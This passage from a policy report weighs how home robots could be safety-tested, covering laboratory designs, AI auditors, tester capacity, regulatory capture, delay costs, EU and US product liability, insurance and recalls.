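The European Commission proposed loosening these rules in December 2025. Morgan Lewis' *European Commission Issues Proposal to Simplify Medical Devices Regulations* (2025) reports that notified bodies would make surprise audits only "for-cause" and surveillance audits less often. The industry group MedTech Europe (2026) argues that this would focus scrutiny where the risk is greatest. The change would save money on auditing reliable companies, but it relies on someone noticing a reason to visit, and TÜV missed such a reason in 2004. As of June 2026, the changes were still a proposal.

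### Four ways to organise testing

Lawmakers who want outside testing of robots have several designs to choose from, and each has a different weakness.

| Who tests | Independence | Expertise | Capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A government laboratory** | Does not need the maker's business, but is open to political pressure | Must compete with robot companies for engineers | Depends on its budget, and a single laboratory may have a long queue |
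| **An accredited private laboratory that the maker chooses** | Risks losing clients if it is strict | Can specialise and learn from many makers' robots | Can grow with demand |
| **A private laboratory that the regulator assigns** | Good, if the fee is fixed and someone checks the results | Similar, but it may have to learn an unfamiliar robot | Can grow with demand, but needs several qualified laboratories |
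| **The maker's own laboratory under outside supervision** | Weak, because the staff work for the maker | Usually knows the robot best | Has the equipment already, but needs supervisors |

The Gujarat experiment is evidence for having the regulator assign private laboratories instead of letting makers choose them. It doesn't show how either arrangement compares with testing by a government laboratory or by the maker under supervision.

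Letting makers choose their laboratories is a problem even if every laboratory is honest. If a maker can go to ten laboratories and show the regulator only the best result, an unsafe robot is as likely to pass as if the maker had run the test ten times itself. The EU's medical device rules address this by requiring manufacturers to disclose earlier applications to other notified bodies, the organisations that assess devices. The laboratories that OSHA recognises to test workplace products also have an incentive to please clients, although OSHA audits them every year.

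An advantage of supervising the maker's own laboratory is that the people who know the robot best run the tests. But they may not report bad results. At Boeing, employees who acted for the regulator knew about an alarming test result and apparently did not pass it on. A supervisor would therefore need to choose some of the test scenarios, watch the trials and receive the raw recordings directly.

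A mixture would probably work better than any single design. Many laboratories can measure how hard an arm pushes or how quickly it stops, so a regulator could assign those tests to laboratories at random. It could rely on the maker's laboratory to test the control model at first, with an outside team choosing secret scenarios. A small government laboratory could then repeat a random sample of both kinds of test, as the engineering colleges did in Gujarat.

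### Proposals for AI auditors

Recent proposals to audit AI developers rely heavily on private bodies. SB 813, a California bill introduced in 2025, proposed that the state's attorney general designate private organisations to certify AI systems. Developers of certified systems would have gained some protection from injury claims. This would be risky if a developer could choose among several certifiers, because a lenient certificate would also weaken the threat of a lawsuit.

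In January 2026 Miles Brundage, who had led policy research at OpenAI, launched the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute to promote independent audits of the companies that build the most advanced models. Such audits could examine how a company tests its models and whether it reports the results fairly, but they would not measure physical risks, such as whether a robot's arm could injure a child's hand.

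AI safety institutes have a similar limitation. Britain's AI Security Institute is best known for its work on software, such as the hacking exercise it gave Claude Mythos 5. Its staff know how to look for behaviour that a developer did not intend, which is the hardest part of testing a control model. But an institute would also need robots, test dummies, force gauges and engineers who understand machinery. No institute seems to have published a safety test of a home humanoid.

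Notified bodies that assess machinery, by contrast, know about brakes, guards and emergency stops, but there is little public evidence on how well they can judge a learned system for detecting people. EU law requires more of notified bodies that assess medical devices containing high-risk AI. According to the law firm Gleiss Lutz, these bodies must meet some of the AI Act's requirements, and EU negotiators agreed in May 2026 to keep the devices fully under the Act. Machinery left that system in July, so the Commission's replacement rules should specify what a notified body must know about AI before it assesses a robot.

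### Are there enough testers?

If too few laboratories are ready when a testing law takes effect, safe products will wait in the same queue as dangerous ones. This happened with medical devices in Europe. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) says that the number of notified bodies, which certify devices, was "very low" when the new rules took effect in 2021, and that this created bottlenecks. Many manufacturers were not ready either. To avoid shortages, the EU extended the transition to the end of 2027 or 2028, depending on the device. By December 2025 it had 51 notified bodies for medical devices, but the Commission said a slow and fragmented process still limited capacity.

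For robots, the number of testers needed depends mostly on which updates the law requires to be fully tested. Suppose 20 companies each release an update every month, and a full set of tests takes one team two weeks. Testing all 240 updates in a year would take about ten teams. If only two major updates a year from each company needed the full tests, two teams would be enough.

A shortage of experts is therefore a good reason to start with the physical tests that laboratories already understand and add tests of the control model as more people learn to run them. It is a weaker reason to reject outside testing altogether, because few engineers will specialise in this work unless someone is required to pay for it.

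### Trade secrets

Outside testers can run many safety tests without learning a robot maker's secrets, which makers may object to sharing, especially with a laboratory that also works for a competitor. A laboratory can measure how hard a robot hits a dummy, or ask it to put away a knife, without seeing the robot's code or training data.

Other tests need inside information. A tester who knows that a company trained its robot mostly in tidy homes will want to try it in a cluttered one. The law could require testers to keep such details confidential and could limit their movement between employers. The EU's medical device rules, reproduced in Advisera's *Full text of EU MDR (Medical Device Regulation)*, bar a notified body's staff for three years from assessing a former employer or consulting client.

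Confidentiality should cover the robot's design but not its safety results. If the number of trials and failures were published, buyers would learn a good deal about the robot's risks, while competitors would learn little about how it works.

### Could the industry capture the regulator?

Economists call a regulator "captured" when it serves the companies it is supposed to control. A captured regulator could assign a lenient laboratory, set an easy standard or ignore bad results. Test results could therefore still favor the maker even if the regulator chooses the tester.

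Duflo and colleagues considered whether regulatory capture could explain why so many readings in Gujarat fell just below the limit. The regulator might have set the limit where plants could narrowly meet it. The colleges' checks ruled this out, because the true readings were spread widely and many were above the limit. Without independent measurements, the researchers could not have known whether the standard was easy or the reports were false.

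Capture is also hard to distinguish from a reasonable response to complaints. Industry groups welcome the EU's plan for fewer surprise audits, but the Commission found that the current rules often impose disproportionate costs. The plan might also create a new kind of dependence. It would cut notified bodies' fees by at least half for the smallest companies, and Technology Industries of Finland's *Extensive Proposal to Amend Medical Device Regulations* warns that this could concentrate the work in a few large notified bodies. A regulator might hesitate to suspend one of them if hundreds of manufacturers relied on its certificates.

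Random assignment helps prevent capture by leaving officials less room to do favours. The people who repeat the tests should also change from time to time, since Duflo and colleagues warn that checkers could start to collude with the auditors they check. If the regulator published how often each laboratory passed robots that later failed a repeat test, journalists and competitors could spot a lenient laboratory even when officials preferred to overlook it.

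## What would compulsory testing cost, and could liability or insurance replace it?

In Gujarat, an honest audit cost nearly twice what plants had been paying. Besides adding fees, a testing law can delay products, keep small companies out of the market and leave people exposed to dangers that the delayed products would have reduced. Only the burdens that the law adds should count against it, since a careful company would run many of the tests anyway.

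### Fees, delay and deterred entrants

Suppose the required tests cost $10 million. A company that sells 10,000 robots spends $1,000 on each, or 5% of the price of a $20,000 robot. A start-up that expects to sell 500 would have to spend $20,000 on each, so it would probably never enter the market. The loss of such start-ups doesn't appear in any budget, but it may be large. Rogers found that many more new companies entered medical device markets after the FDA relaxed its review. Lawmakers could limit this loss by requiring fewer tests for small, supervised fleets, which can injure fewer people.

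Delay loses the company sales and keeps buyers from using the product. If a laundry robot saves a household three hours a week, 10,000 households lose a total of 780,000 hours during a six-month delay, although they keep their money in the meantime.

How delay affects injuries depends on how dangerous the job already is. If people doing the job suffer *h* serious injuries per million hours and the robot would cause *r*, then delaying *N* million hours of robot work causes (*h* − *r*) × *N* extra serious injuries. When *r* is larger than *h*, the delay prevents serious injuries.

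### The cost of waiting for safer cars

The best-known estimate of the harm from delay concerns driverless cars. *The Enemy of Good*, a 2017 RAND report by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves, compares releasing the cars when they are slightly safer than human drivers with waiting until they are nearly perfect. Kalra and Groves ran 500 scenarios, two of which appear in RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017).

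| | Early release | Late release |
|---|---|---|
| **Cars go on sale** | 2020 | 2040 |
| **Safety at launch** | 10% safer than the average human driver | Nearly perfect |
| **Time until they drive 80% of all miles** | 40 years | 30 years |
| **Lives saved by 2070** | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

In the early-release scenario, the cars improve with experience and are about 90% safer than human drivers by 2035. Early release saved more lives over the long term in all 500 scenarios and over the near term in most of them.

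These results depend on the user's assumptions, because the model does not predict how fast people will buy the cars or how fast the cars will improve, according to RAND's documentation. The early-release scenario also assumes that the cars are 10% safer when they go on sale. Someone has to establish that, and Kalra and Groves acknowledged that no accepted method existed. Their study therefore supports a modest pass mark but gives little support for selling cars without a test. A six-month testing requirement is also a much shorter delay than a 20-year wait.

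RAND disclosed that Kalra's spouse had co-founded Nuro, a driverless-vehicle company, and said he had no influence on the report. Kalra thought driverless vehicles should probably be released when they were somewhere between slightly better than average and nearly perfect, because a public backlash after one crash could halt the industry.

Part of the early-release scenario now looks realistic. Waymo's reported 95% reduction in crashes with serious injuries or deaths is in the range that the scenario reaches in 2035, although RAND's model counts deaths, on which Waymo still has too little data. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), the study behind the IIHS figures, found that Waymo cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles serious enough to report to the police, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. It warns that a lower rate than humans does not make a car "safe", because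 the human average includes drunk and distracted drivers. Nearly half of the Waymo cars in these crashes were empty, so there were fewer people to injure.

Delaying Waymo would therefore do measurable harm. Waymo estimated that its fleet, then driving 4 million miles a week, prevented one serious-injury crash about every eight days. At that rate, taking the fleet off the road for six months would mean about 23 more such crashes. But Waymo achieved this record with a fleet it runs itself, and each new version has to pass the company's safety review before release. Waymo cites the RAND study as a reason not to wait for perfection, but it still keeps that review.

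Other companies may not be as safe. Teoh and colleagues point to two crashes that helped end driverless programmes. An Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018, and in 2023 a Cruise car dragged a woman whom another vehicle had knocked into its path. Releasing an unsafe car early can therefore also delay the benefits of safer ones.

Folding laundry hardly ever injures anyone, so *h* is close to zero, and delaying a laundry robot that sometimes hurts people would prevent injuries. The case against delay is stronger for a gutter-cleaning robot. If people on ladders suffered 20 serious injuries per million hours and the robot caused one, a delay that left people to do 10 million hours of gutter cleaning would lead to 190 extra injuries. A regulator could reasonably accept more uncertainty about the gutter robot, though it should still check that the robot doesn't fall on passers-by.

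### Did type approval slow driverless cars?

James Owens, a former acting administrator of NHTSA who is now Nuro's chief legal officer, argues that slow type approval held back autonomous vehicle development in many countries, while the more flexible American system attracted early testing and investment (*Enabling American Innovation Through a National Safety Framework for Autonomous Vehicles*, 2025).

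The timing fits, but the United States also had the largest technology companies and plenty of venture capital. China has large robotaxi fleets too, though it requires government approval before a new car model goes on sale. American standards that assume a human driver can also cause delays. RAND has pointed out that Google had to ask NHTSA in 2015 how it could certify its driverless designs.

Owens also argues that although flexibility helps while companies are experimenting, a company about to build thousands of cars wants to know which requirements it will have to meet. Owens warns that investment could move abroad if other countries settle their rules first. This suggests that a robot law should allow supervised trials and set clear requirements for general sale. Owens would also have companies share data on unusual road situations, so that the industry needs fewer test miles overall.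 Robot makers could share data on dangerous household situations, which would make testing cheaper for start-ups.

### What an injured person must prove in Europe

If testing before sale is expensive, a government could instead make it easier to sue after an injury. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive, does this for products that go on the market after 9 December 2026.

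Suppose a home robot in Munich drops a hot pan on a visitor. To hold the maker liable, the visitor only has to prove that the robot was defective and that the defect caused the injury, not that the maker was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the law requires or that people are entitled to expect.

Software counts as a product under the Directive, whether it runs on the robot or in the cloud. If another company supplied a defective control model, the visitor can claim against both that company and the robot's maker. The maker also remains liable for defects that arise after sale from its updates or from the robot's own learning. It cannot avoid this liability through a contract term or by arguing that it never intended the behaviour.

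The visitor would still struggle to prove a defect inside a neural network, so the Directive eases the burden in several ways:

- If the claim is plausible, the court can order the maker to disclose relevant evidence, such as test records.
- If the maker refuses, the court presumes that the robot was defective. It does the same if the robot broke a mandatory safety requirement or obviously malfunctioned.
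- If proof is still excessively difficult because of technical complexity, the visitor only has to show that a defect was likely, or that it was a likely cause of the injury.

The maker can try to rebut each presumption. It can also escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available, although member states may restrict this defence. The standard is the most advanced knowledge accessible to anyone, so a maker cannot use the defence merely because it chose not to test. This reduces the advantage of staying ignorant, a weakness Polinsky and Shavell identified in disclosure rules.

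In the earlier example of a firm deciding whether to spend $10 million on tests, raising the share of successful claims from 50% to 80% was enough to make the firm test. The Directive might have a similar effect, but no court has applied it yet. It also does little about firms that cannot pay. It allows member states to set up funds for victims of insolvent companies but doesn't require them to.

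### What an injured person must prove in the United States

American product liability is mostly state law. An injured person generally has to show that the product was defective when it left the maker and that the defect caused the injury. For design defects, many states also require the person to show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk. Other states ask, sometimes as a second option, whether the product was as safe as an ordinary consumer would expect. A claimant can also argue that the maker failed to warn of a danger.

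When a robot injures someone, it may be easier to show that a force limiter would have prevented the injury than to show that different training data would have. The law therefore probably gives makers more reason to add physical safeguards than to improve the control model. American courts give claimants broad access to a company's documents, but claimants need expensive experts to interpret them. Many courts also do not treat failure to test as a separate ground for a claim, so the claimant still has to identify a defect.

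Claimants can win, but it takes time. In August 2025 a Miami jury ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million over a fatal 2019 crash involving its Autopilot driver-assistance system. Tesla said it would appeal. A verdict of that size could bankrupt a young robot company before the victims received most of the money.

Liability can also deter useful products, just as testing can. The economists Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo studied what happened to medical implants after raw-material suppliers were sued over failed jaw implants around 1990. Some large suppliers stopped selling to implant makers, and patenting of new implants fell sharply. A company that supplies control models to many small robot makers might react the same way if it had far more money than they did, making it the obvious company to sue.

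### Would insurers demand the tests?

Compulsory insurance could solve the problem of firms that cannot pay damages. Suppose the firm in the earlier example had to insure against the full $200 million of harm. Testing cuts the risk of an accident by 10 percentage points and half of all claims succeed, so testing would save the insurer an expected $10 million. If the insurer passed this saving on, the firm would break even on its $10 million of tests. If 80% of claims succeeded, the premium would fall by $16 million and the firm would gain $6 million by testing.

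This works only if the insurer can tell a well-tested robot from a badly tested one. For driverless taxis, it can use past claims. The insurer Swiss Re worked with Waymo on a study of 25 million driverless miles, which found 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than for human drivers. Even compared with drivers of recent car models, the reductions were 86% and 90%.

Home humanoids have no comparable record, and insurers are cautious about AI in general. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for claims arising from generative AI. The exclusions target systems that produce content such as text and images, so insurers and policyholders may dispute whether they apply to a robot's movements. Some insurers see an opportunity, and since 2018 Munich Re has sold cover that pays out when an AI system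 performs worse than its developer promised.

An insurer with no claims data would have to rely on tests, so insurance would change who demands testing but would not remove the need for it. In the 1890s, American fire insurers helped fund the organisation that became Underwriters Laboratories because they did not know which electrical products were safe. An insurer has more reason to be strict than a laboratory paid by the maker, because the insurer loses money if a dangerous product passes. But it has little reason to prevent injuries that never lead to a claim.

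Insurance can also spare victims the need to prove a defect. Under a British law of 2018, the insurer of a self-driving car must compensate people the car injures while driving itself. The insurer can then try to recover the money from the maker.

### When liability and testing work better together

Two of Shavell's reasons for regulating safety are that some firms cannot pay damages and some victims do not sue. *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation* (Kolstad, Ulen and Johnson, 1990) adds that under the negligence rule, a firm often doesn't know how much care a court will require. This is a reason to regulate even if every victim sues and every firm can pay.

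Let *x* be the firm's spending on tests, *A(x)* the expected harm and *R(x)* the chance that a court would find the spending too low. The best spending for society minimises *x* + *A(x)*, but the firm minimises *x* + *R(x)A(x)*. More testing helps the firm both by reducing the harm it may have to pay for and by making a court less likely to find its spending too low. If courts are very hard to predict, the second benefit is small and the firm tests too little, but if they are fairly predictable, a little extra testing removes most of the risk of being found liable, so the firm may test too much.

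In this illustration, the firm's chance of losing in an unpredictable court falls from 60% with no tests to 45% with $15 million of tests. In a predictable court, the firm always loses if it spends $5 million or less on tests, loses half the time at $10 million and never loses at $15 million. All figures are in millions of dollars, and the lowest cost in each column is in bold.

| Spending on tests | Expected harm | Society's cost | Firm's cost, predictable court | Firm's cost, unpredictable court | Unpredictable court and a $5m legal minimum |
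|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 18 | Illegal |
| 5 | 20 | 25 | 25 | **16** | 25 |
| 10 | 13 | **23** | 16.5 | 16.5 | **21.8** |
| 15 | 10 | 25 | **15** | 19.5 | 23.2 |

When the firm cannot predict how a court will rule, it spends $5 million, although $10 million would be best. A legal minimum of $5 million corrects this underspending, even though the firm was already spending that much. The firm now knows that no court will accept less than the minimum, so its chance of losing at $10 million rises from 50% to about 91% (0.50 ÷ 0.55), and it no longer expects to avoid liability by spending $5 million.

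The regulator can therefore set the legal minimum below the best level of testing and rely on liability for the rest. Kolstad and colleagues also show that a minimum makes things worse if firms are already too careful. *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation* (Ewerhart and Schmitz, 1998) found that the argument needed one more mild assumption. *The complementary role of liability and safety regulation* reaches a similar conclusion for deaths and serious injuries, which money cannot fully compensate.

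Home robots seem to fit the unpredictable case, because courts have hardly begun to decide what counts as careful testing of a learned control model. The argument matters less under the EU's Directive, where liability doesn't depend on whether the maker was careless, though courts there will still have to decide how much safety people are entitled to expect.

The benefit disappears if approval protects the maker from lawsuits. A firm that became immune by meeting the $5 million minimum would spend only $5 million, and society's cost would be $25 million instead of $23 million. To get the best result, the regulator would have to know that the right figure was $10 million and require it. Makers of fully approved medical devices have much of this protection, as Riegel's case showed. Rogers found that injuries fell where device makers lost legal protection, which is tentative evidence that such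 immunity does harm.

The EU has linked testing and liability in a safer way. Breaking a mandatory safety rule strengthens the injured person's case, but a maker that passes the required tests can still be held liable.

### What recalls can and cannot repair

A third alternative is to sell robots and fix them when problems appear. Remote updates make this more attractive than it used to be. In 2017 the CPSC reported that consumers returned or repaired only about 6% of recalled products in their homes, whereas a robot maker can update most of its fleet overnight.

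Even a fast fix comes after some people have been hurt. Suppose 10,000 robots each work four hours a day and share a fault that seriously injures someone once in every 100,000 hours of work. They would injure one person every two and a half days. If the maker notices a pattern after five injuries and takes 30 days to write, test and release a fix, about 17 people will have been hurt. The maker could order the robots to stop in the meantime, but it might hesitate to do so on the evidence of five injuries.

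An update also can't strengthen a weak joint or add a missing sensor. It may reduce the danger by limiting the robot's speed, but that makes the robot less useful. Because an update can introduce a new fault, the maker has to test the fix as well.

Recalls also depend on honest reports. After the 2023 crash, Cruise recalled the software in 950 cars, but NHTSA later penalised the company for failing to report fully that its car had dragged the woman. Even complete reports can be hard to use. Teoh and colleagues had to reduce 1,692 federal records to 977 separate incidents, then read the descriptions one by one to judge how serious each crash was. Companies had redacted parts of nearly all of them.

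A maker might avoid a recall for fear that it would help injured people sue. The European Union's Directive reduces this fear: courts may consider a recall, but may not presume from it alone that the product was defective.

A product can do much good despite a serious fault that engineers fix later, as airbags did. *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues) cites estimates that frontal airbags saved 50,457 American lives from 1975 to 2017, while inflating airbags had killed 320 people by the start of 2009. Many of the dead were children or small adults sitting too close. Manufacturers later reduced the danger in new cars by making airbags less forceful. Compulsory testing did not prevent these deaths and may have contributed to them. For years, the federal crash test used an unbelted dummy the size of an average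 man, which encouraged manufacturers to build powerful airbags. Regulators added dummies representing small women and children only after the deaths.
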